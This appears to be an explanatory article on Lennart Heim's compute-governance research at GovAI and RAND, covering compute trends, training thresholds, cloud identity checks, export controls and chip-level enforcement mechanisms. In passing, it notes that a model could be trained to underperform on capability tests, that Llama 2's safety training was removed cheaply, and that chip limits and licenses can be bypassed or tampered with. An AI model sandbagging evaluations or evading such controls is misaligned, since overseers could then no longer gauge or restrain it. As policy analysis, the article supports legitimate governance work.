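# Lennart Heim's Research on Governing AI Through Computing Power, at GovAI and RAND

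## Who is Lennart Heim, and what did he do at GovAI and RAND?

Lennart Heim is a computer engineer turned policy researcher who became known for arguing that the chips behind advanced artificial intelligence give governments a practical way to oversee it. People in the field call computing power "compute". Heim's subject, compute governance, is the use of control over compute, or information about it, to pursue AI policy goals, such as knowing who is building the most capable systems or keeping rivals from getting them. He studied it first at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group with British and American arms, and then at RAND, an American research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. During those years, the ideas he studied entered law. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, and regulators in both the US and the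 EU began to treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign that the model might pose risks.

### Career

Heim studied computer engineering at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich. He was working on AI and compute by the summer of 2021, when he held a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a program on threats to humanity's survival. That October, he published *Compute governance and conclusions*, the third part of his series on compute and very advanced AI, on the Effective Altruism Forum. By February 2022 he was at GovAI. He also co-founded Epoch, now called Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

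Heim was a research fellow at GovAI and an advisor to Epoch in June 2023, according to *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), a podcast interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. In the interview, he said he divided his time between strategy, meaning what the world would need in 10 or 15 years if AI became very capable, and the policies governments should adopt now to get there. He led GovAI's work on compute governance, according to *Lennart Heim*, his author biography at Lawfare.

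Heim was an associate information scientist at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's interview with him, *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He kept a formal tie to GovAI after the move. His GovAI staff page, *Lennart Heim*, lists him as an adjunct fellow and names RAND as his employer. He also gave a GovAI email address for correspondence on Sastry and Heim (2024), a long paper with many co-authors on computing power and AI governance, published in February 2024, though much of it was presumably written before he moved.

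Another author biography, Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, confirms that he led compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. On October 1, 2025, RAND merged that center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and emerging technologies, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST). Heim worked at CAST for only his last three months at RAND, though he has since used its name to describe the job. RAND says that donors support much of CAST's research and describes that work as independently initiated.

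He was also a professor of policy analysis at RAND's graduate school, then called the Pardee RAND Graduate School and now the RAND School of Public Policy. He taught a class on AI governance there, and his assigned readings included "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters", a list of good habits for estimating the probability of future events. Heim began forecasting on CSET-Foretell, a public platform that RAND now runs under another name, and RAND counts him among its "Pro Forecasters" for his track record. He belonged to a group there that correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also applied forecasting to his policy work. He told RAND that the time to alert policymakers is when a trend is exponential, and that export controls on chips rest on the forecasts that AI systems will need compute and that AI hardware will improve.

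Since leaving RAND, Heim has worked independently, based in Washington. In 2026 he said his projects included work on China's semiconductor industry, work on how society adapts to more capable AI, and attempts to get AI to do some of his own policy work. He still regularly advised governments and AI companies, and had not yet settled on his "next big bet".

### How his subjects changed in Washington

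Heim's publications at GovAI seem focused on how any responsible government might regulate AI. They include responses to the UK's Future of Compute Review and to several US requests for comment, a report on international governance of civilian AI, and a survey of 51 experts on safety practices at leading AI companies. Two papers concern cloud companies, which rent out computing power. One proposes that the US government require these companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks must.

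The pieces Heim put forward from his RAND years are narrower and more clearly written for American readers. Their main subject is competition between the US and China, a side issue in most of his GovAI work. *Understanding the AI Diffusion Framework* explains a January 2025 US rule on worldwide AI chip exports, including why Heim thought China could not easily fill the gap the rule would leave. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* addresses a worry common in Washington in 2025 and argues that America's real advantage is something other than the quality of its models.

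His new employer explains part of this. The Technology and Security Policy Center existed to study both technology competition and technology risks, and its founding director, Jeff Alstott, had worked on both at the White House, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a conference biography. People there wanted to know how a given export rule would affect China. Outside events probably explain as much as his employer does. The US government had been tightening chip controls since October 2022, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 would have drawn any compute researcher to the same questions.

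The emphasis of Heim's work shifted after he moved to RAND, but he didn't drop his older subjects. He had already discussed export restrictions at length with Wiblin and Harris in 2023, before the move. While he was at RAND, a European data protection conference listed him for a panel on the EU AI Act's criteria for risky models (CPDP, *Lennart Heim*). The GovAI list, which was updated after he left, also includes work on outside audits of AI companies' safety commitments and on identifiers for AI systems.

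### Compute, and who supplies it

Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the field had not settled on a definition of compute, and that he usually meant the hardware needed to develop and deploy AI systems. An AI chip here means a high-end data center processor designed or used for AI work. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), developed from the chips that draw images in video games.

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one simple piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Two quantities built on it are easy to confuse, and Heim complained in the same interview that newspapers kept doing so. A total amount of computation is a number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The relation is the same as between distance and speed. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, has a top speed of 312 trillion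 FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running flat out for a week performs

312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Real chips fall short of their top speed because they spend time waiting for data. The top speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, so AI developers have moved toward using them. Legal limits on chip exports are based on a chip's speed, while thresholds in AI regulation are based on the total computation that went into a model.

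AI systems use compute at two stages, training and inference. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. During inference, the trained model answers a question or carries out a task. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular service produces billions of answers. Heim included both stages in the reading list on compute that he kept for newcomers.

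Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but do not make them. Google and Amazon also design their own, the TPU and Trainium series. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and produces a set of files describing the chip's physical layout, which the designer sends to a factory. For nearly all AI chips, that factory belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

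A finished chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and usually goes into a data center, where the owner may use it or rent it out. Companies commonly rent even from competitors. Netflix, for example, runs on Amazon's computers, although Amazon has a rival video service. In 2023 Heim told Wiblin and Harris that most AI developers were cloud providers or had partnered with one.

Wiblin asked Heim why a supercomputer needs tiny transistors when, unlike a phone, it can fill a warehouse with a larger number of cruder chips. Heim answered that smaller transistors use less energy for each operation, and energy is a large part of the cost. They also give off less heat, which lets the chip run faster. And the chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly over very fast links, which work only over short cables, so spreading the work across a bigger building slows it down. Using more chips therefore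 only partly makes up for using cruder ones, and it costs more.

### Measuring the growth of compute

Heim's best-known early work estimated how fast the compute used to train AI systems was growing. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled a dataset of 123 milestone AI systems, about three times as many as any earlier collection, and recorded how much compute it took to train each one. They plotted systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time. A straight line on such a chart means that compute doubles at regular intervals, and a steeper line means a shorter interval.

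They found that training compute grew roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, until about 2010. The doubling time then fell to about six months with the arrival of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that underlies modern AI. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo. These models used around 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems of the time. The table compares these results with the latest figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The yearly growth rates for the 2022 study are calculated from its doubling times.

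| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All (19) | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale (72) | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale (16) | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The study also explained a disagreement about how fast training compute was growing. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had estimated from 15 systems that it was doubling every 3.4 months. Three years later Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, which used the most compute of any model in 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues replied that both estimates had drawn a single line through a small sample that contained two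 trends. The 2018 line looked extremely steep because it crossed the jump of 2015, while Lyzhov's looked nearly flat because it started just after the jump.

The weak point was the boundary between regular and large models. The team first sorted the systems by intuition, worked out a statistical rule for the split afterward, and said they were not confident in it. They also warned that the slower growth among large models might be noise, because there were only 16 of them. The slowdown disappeared when they looked only at models that had set a record for compute.

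That caution was justified. Epoch AI estimates that compute at the frontier grew 5× a year, with a range of 4× to 6×. Its estimate covers a different set of models, so it is not a strict test, but such fast growth is hard to reconcile with a lasting slowdown. It fits the six-month doubling time far better than the ten-month one. Over four years, compute grows about 30-fold at 2.3× a year, the rate implied by a ten-month doubling time, and more than 600-fold at 5× a year.

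Better chips account for only part of the growth. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, while the cost of training has risen 3.5× annually. Together, those rates multiply to a little over 5× a year, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. The 2022 paper had already concluded that cutting-edge research now required a very large compute budget and the engineers to use it, two things few organizations have.

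## Why did he argue for governing AI through chips, and what could the chips enforce?

If only a few organizations can afford the largest training runs, a government that can see and control large amounts of compute can oversee most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest version of this argument. Its corresponding authors were Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Heim, and Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that many of the proposals would affect. According to a notice in the paper, no author necessarily agrees with every claim. The group also differed widely on which of the paper's policy ideas, if any, governments should adopt. The paper is therefore better evidence of which ideas Heim thought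 worth studying than of which he wanted enacted.

### Four properties of compute

Heim's argument starts from "scaling laws", the finding that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Skill at any particular task is harder to predict, so compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Governments can still act on it, because compute has four useful properties.

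**Detectability.** One chip is easy to hide, but thousands running together are not. Amazon's cloud division had recently announced a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A standard Nvidia system with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs

(20,000 ÷ 8) × 10.2 kW ≈ 25.5 megawatts,

before cooling, storage and networking. The largest sites draw more than 100 megawatts, and Heim and his co-author Konstantin Pilz estimated that only about 140 of those existed in 2023. Datasets and algorithms leave no such trace. Still, a satellite image of a data center does not show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centers hold general-purpose machines.

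Chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

**Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Talent is much harder to measure, since citation counts estimate a researcher's ability poorly. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government may control people.

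The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designed over 90% of data center GPUs, and only ASML made the machines that print the finest circuits. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinates nuclear export rules.

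Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

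They reached these ratings by argument rather than measurement, but the overall ranking is hard to dispute. Compute scores high on the first three rows largely because chips are physical objects. Concentration, however, describes the industry as it stands, and export controls, the best-known current use of compute governance, give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

### Why regulate development as well as use?

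Most product regulation deals with sale and use, such as by banning unsafe goods or making manufacturers pay for harm. Sastry and colleagues expected similar rules for AI, but thought they would not prevent the worst outcomes. A single copy of a model runs on little hardware, so once someone steals or publishes a model, nobody can find all the copies. A model can also do great harm even if few people use it, because one user who gets a working design for a pathogen can share it with the world. Even a model that never leaves the company could be dangerous, since it may have access to private code and to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Regulators therefore need to act while the developer is still building the model, and compute is the input they can track best at that stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly regulates the chemicals used to make weapons.

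The argument for acting early is persuasive. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model, researchers removed its safety training with $200 and one GPU, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. But the same case also shows the limits of compute governance, because no regulator could realistically track every GPU.

The step from regulating development to tracking compute is weaker. Only a handful of companies worked at the frontier in 2024, and all were well known in the field. A government could have required safety tests and better security from them without tracking any chips. Tracking helps mainly with developers that lie or that nobody knows about. It is therefore more useful for overseeing foreign developers than domestic ones, since a government can demand records from companies at home but usually not from those abroad.

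### What governments could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues grouped the possible policies under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Heim had done the most work on visibility, focusing on cloud companies. Most developers rent chips, so a regulator can know where the chips are without knowing who is using them.

In 2023 Janet Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers run "know your customer" identity checks on anyone who buys very large amounts of AI compute, and report large-scale use to the government. A provider could recognize a probable large training run without reading anyone's data. It already bills by the chip-hour, and it knows which chips a customer rents and how they are linked. It could also look at network traffic, because a cluster that answers the public's questions exchanges data with the internet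 constantly, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. The provider could then check who was behind the run and notify the regulator. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and others gave providers a broader role, which included keeping records, verifying customers' activities and acting against those who broke the rules.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for such checks on foreign customers who bought enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting that much would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions imply far more. An H100 working at 30% of its top speed of 990 trillion operations per second would take

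10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 94 million hours. At their price of $5.60 an hour, the bill is roughly $520 million. The $100 million figure matches a run the size of GPT-4's, which was about a fifth as large. On either figure the checks would have spared individuals and university labs.

A rule for cloud providers alone would miss much of the work of companies such as Google and Meta, which own their chips and would have to report on themselves. Customers who dislike scrutiny may also move to providers in countries with looser rules. A provider loses money whenever it turns a customer away, so the paper proposes that regulators, rather than providers, decide the conditions of access.

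Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. A mild form is giving academics computer time, as programs in the US and Britain do. The boldest version in the paper is a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them at a pace they considered safe. They might review the evidence every six months and, if AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, deliver only half of each order and hold the rest. They could rent out the held chips for other work, such as graphics, to recover some of the cost. But the reserve would probably raise prices, and its stock would lose value as better chips came out. It would also let a few officials set the speed of a whole technical field, and the paper leaves open whether anyone should have that power.

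Enforcement covers preventing violations and responding to them. One idea is to alter AI chips so that they start a very large job only after several parties, perhaps a regulator and an independent auditor, have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, which require more than one authorized person. No company could then take a catastrophic risk alone. But any party with a veto could also block useful work, and each would need details of the training run that developers guard closely. Sastry and colleagues called this kind of technical enforcement "highly speculative".

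### Risks and guardrails

Critics had objected to such powers before the paper appeared. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power. The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised similar concerns, including that established companies would influence the regulator to serve their own interests. Sastry and colleagues cited both critics. They acknowledged that governments could use control over compute to violate civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and they proposed five guardrails.

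Their main recommendation for protecting privacy was to exempt consumer hardware and non-AI chips. They estimated that high-end data center AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a rule about them need not affect ordinary computing. They also recommended technology that reveals as little as possible, ideally a single bit indicating whether a computation followed the rules. This would also reduce the danger of leaks. A regulator with the details of every frontier training run would be an obvious target for spies, and a leak could help the rivals the rules were meant to slow down.

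Two guardrails deal with concentrated power. Governments should control compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great to compensate for afterward, and the law should provide safeguards such as judicial review and whistleblower protection. The remaining guardrail is to review the controls at least once a year so that outdated ones do not stay in place.

These protections do more to prevent abuse than to make compute governance effective. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as models like GPT-4. If a similarly small model were dangerous, rules that exempt small-scale compute would not cover it. Evasion is also hard to prevent, because buyers can turn to smugglers or use more chips of a lower grade. An annual review would at best detect this. The paper proposes using large-scale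 compute, which can be governed, to develop defenses against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases before falling training costs make dangerous capabilities more widely available.

Howard's objection still holds in one respect despite the guardrails, because a later government can repeal the laws that restrain a regulator while the lock built into a chip remains. However, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, argued in a December report that keeping AI from malicious users without export controls could require intrusive surveillance. It saw mechanisms built into AI hardware as a possible way to get security with less loss of freedom. Whether they would achieve this depends on what information the chips report and who receives it.

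### What a chip could prove, limit or refuse

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) that helps verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. Weaker versions already exist. *New Funding Round on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* cites iPhones, which Apple designed to block apps from outside its store, and Nvidia graphics cards that the company slowed down for cryptocurrency mining. Miners had found ways around Nvidia's limit by 2022, which shows that such restrictions can be bypassed.

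The simplest mechanism for AI chips would prove roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. No signal travels faster than light, so the time *t* between message and reply sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × *t*) ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The chip must actually be closer, because signals in real cables travel slower than light in a vacuum. This location check reveals little about the owner's business and may not require new hardware. According to rebuilding.tech's policy proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, existing advanced chips could support it with little delay, while some other mechanisms may need years of research. The check works only if the owner cannot forge the chip's identity. It also doesn't show who is using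 the chip, since a customer can rent it from another country.

A chip could also prove facts about its work, such as how much computation a training run used. An AI company could then show an inspector that it had kept to an agreement without handing over the model. Privacy is a more serious problem here, because the evidence comes from some of the company's most valuable secrets. One approach uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), sealed areas of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* cautions against dismissing them, but also against treating them as a cure-all, because there are known kinds of attack and the manufacturer has to be trusted. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI.

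Another design limits how many chips can work together. Chips in an approved group would exchange data at full speed, but their links to outside chips would be very slow. Since large training runs depend on fast links, the owner could use the group for smaller jobs but not easily combine it with others to train a frontier model. Regulators would need to know very little about the work being done. The drawback is that a limit tight enough to stop a dangerous run might also slow down legitimate science.

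A chip could also be designed to work only with permission. CNAS (2024) had described such "operating licenses" in January. A security module on the chip would regularly need a new key from the manufacturer or a regulator, and a smuggled chip would stop working, or slow down, when its license ran out. Tampering matters most here, because a successful attack would restore the chip's full use. The license system would also be a security risk, since anyone who took control of it could shut down computers that hospitals or banks relied on.

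Another problem with designs that need new hardware is that they do nothing about chips already sold. Growth in the world's computing power partly solves this. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled every year, then two years after a new rule, chips from before the rule would supply only about a ninth of the total, assuming they all still worked. But that ninth would be as much AI computing power as the whole world had when the rule began.

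### Heim's caution and more hopeful designs

Heim studied these mechanisms with Gabriel Kulp and five other colleagues in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper RAND published in January 2024. According to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they examined which export control aims the mechanisms could support, what threats the mechanisms would face, how attackers might compromise them and how designers could protect them. The subtitle refers to exempting chips from export controls. If a chip could reliably enforce the rules itself, the government might not need to restrict its sale.

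In a 2024 blog post, Heim warned against relying on such mechanisms prematurely, though he called the proposals in the January CNAS report reasonable.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They suggested that reliable location checks could let American companies keep selling chips to countries that the US might otherwise cut off for fear of smuggling. They also listed unsolved problems, including how to protect chips from attackers with the resources of a state, and accepted that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing export controls. Kulp, then a RAND fellow, wrote in a personal capacity.

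This is closer to Heim's view than it first appears. O'Gara and colleagues wanted engineers to start early because new hardware takes years to reach the market, and governments would otherwise have no tools when they needed them. Heim warned that policymakers might count on those tools before anyone had shown they worked.

The record of the most ambitious design supports his caution. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would have to enforce rules with no practical way around them and let authorities change those rules without replacing the hardware. Backers gave flexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month, according to *Can Hardware Save Us From Software*. The same account says the technology is not ready for deployment and finds no active flexHEG projects.

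### Location checks before Congress

US lawmakers have concentrated on the easier task of locating chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, explains that the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export.

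The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is worded so broadly that it could become law without adding any new function to chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main terms. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The department could choose location signals or periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a buyer who can predict an inspection can prepare for it, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice.

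The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported his account, relaying an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia can build the function, but it is still unclear how well it would withstand a determined smuggler.

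In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on December 3 to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill. The centerpiece is a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China. Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 5, so the Chip Security Act's requirements were still only a proposal.

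## What can a training compute threshold do, and has the case for it held?

Governments can also regulate AI through compute without changing the chips, by setting a threshold in law and placing duties on any developer whose training run uses more operations than that. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024) defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only for a narrow purpose.

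### A crude first filter

Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk in three steps. More compute goes with lower loss, meaning less error on the training task. Lower loss tends to bring more capability. More capability tends to bring more risk, because people can do more harm by misusing the model and will rely on it more. Each of these relationships is imperfect. Some models got worse at certain tasks as they grew, and a capability can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well institutions cope. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

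They concluded that a threshold should only select models for a closer look. A developer whose model crossed it would notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, could start at the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model proves safe. The EU already uses a threshold this way for online platforms, requiring any with 45 million monthly users to assess the risks it poses to society, whether or not anyone thinks it harmful.

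Heim and Koessler listed six features that make training compute suitable for a threshold. It roughly tracks risk, and it is easy to calculate. Developers can't easily evade a threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. They can estimate compute before training starts, so duties can begin before a dangerous model exists. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares developers with small budgets.

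They compared compute with other possible measures. These are some of their ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
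| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

A model's parameters are its weights. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms. It is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

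Capability tests are the most serious alternative to a compute threshold. They measure something closer to what regulators worry about, but small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a company can pick favorable tests or train a model to do badly on them. A model also can't be tested before it exists. This matters most for duties that apply during training, such as securing the weights, because a rule that governed only a model's release could wait for the test results.

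### What 10^25 operations means in practice

An A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a run at the EU's line takes

10^25 ÷ (1.887 × 10^20) ≈ 53,000 A100-weeks.

With 10,000 chips, that is a little over five weeks. At 40% utilization, meaning 40% of top speed, the run takes

53,000 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 132,500 A100-weeks,

or about 13 weeks on the same 10,000 chips. The number of operations is the same in both cases, which makes it a fairer legal measure than chip-hours. A regulator who works backward from a cloud bill needs to know the utilization, though, or the estimate could be 2.5 times too high.

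Heim and Koessler put computing costs at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they called rather optimistic. Their figures also imply that the chip runs at about 72% of its top speed. At 40%, the costs rise to about $13 million and $126 million. Sastry and colleagues' assumptions imply $520 million for 10^26, mainly because their hourly price is about three times as high. So in 2024 a well-funded startup could already afford to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only a few companies could afford to cross the American threshold of 10^26.

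The gap between the two lines is smaller than it looks. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they grow tenfold in

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years,

or about 20 months. A line that no model has crossed can therefore catch every leading developer within two years.

Heim and Koessler expected regulators to revise their thresholds, but did not think it was obvious whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But better algorithms also bring that capability within reach of more small companies, which may struggle with the paperwork, and this is a reason to raise it. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it. Cheaper chips change who can afford a 10^25 FLOP training run but not how dangerous the resulting model is, and Heim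 and Koessler suspected that EU lawmakers had confused the two when they told the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" in its updates.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds would probably fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, were already present in far smaller models.

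Her main evidence was the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

This comparison overstates her case because it counts parameters rather than compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Meta trained its small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. That gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold difference is still large enough to bring a model under a legal threshold.

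Heim and Koessler replied in the August 2024 version of their paper. They granted that Hooker had raised relevant challenges, but said her essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribed the existing rules. They were right about the purpose of thresholds. Evidence that compute cannot measure a model's danger does little to weaken the case for using it to decide whom to question. The AI Act even lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, while restrictions on deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis.

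The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. A false alarm takes some of a company's time and money, but a model below the threshold gets no scrutiny under it. Hooker showed how a developer could exploit this. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A developer who kept such data below half of the total would face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a smaller model on other grounds, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

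The two sides disagreed less about remedies than their tone suggests. Hooker wanted a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also discussed moving thresholds, and they wanted capability tests to follow the initial compute filter.

### What should count as training?

Heim and Koessler's advice on which compute to count has held up worst. They told regulators to count only pre-training, the first large run, and to leave out post-training, the later work that improves the model. One reason was that researchers had derived scaling laws from pre-training alone. Another was that fine-tuning, the main kind of post-training at the time, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. The third was that many companies fine-tune models that others have built, so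 a full count would mean measuring the same model repeatedly. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they wanted regulators to allow for this when choosing the threshold. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the following month. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers, and the models then work through a problem at length before replying. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, compared o1 with GPT-4o, its probable base model. On a set of very hard science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%, though the extra training probably used less than 10% as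 much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. In an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the score on a mathematics contest from 10% to 71%.

Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, a developer that starts with a 10% share for reasoning would use as much compute on it as on pre-training within four to seven months. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog that quotes the announcement. A specialized coding model may not be typical, but Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report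 that AI labs in general are focusing on reinforcement learning and getting major gains from it.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.6 × 10^25 is well above the EU's threshold, but the model would not be covered under Heim and Koessler's method.

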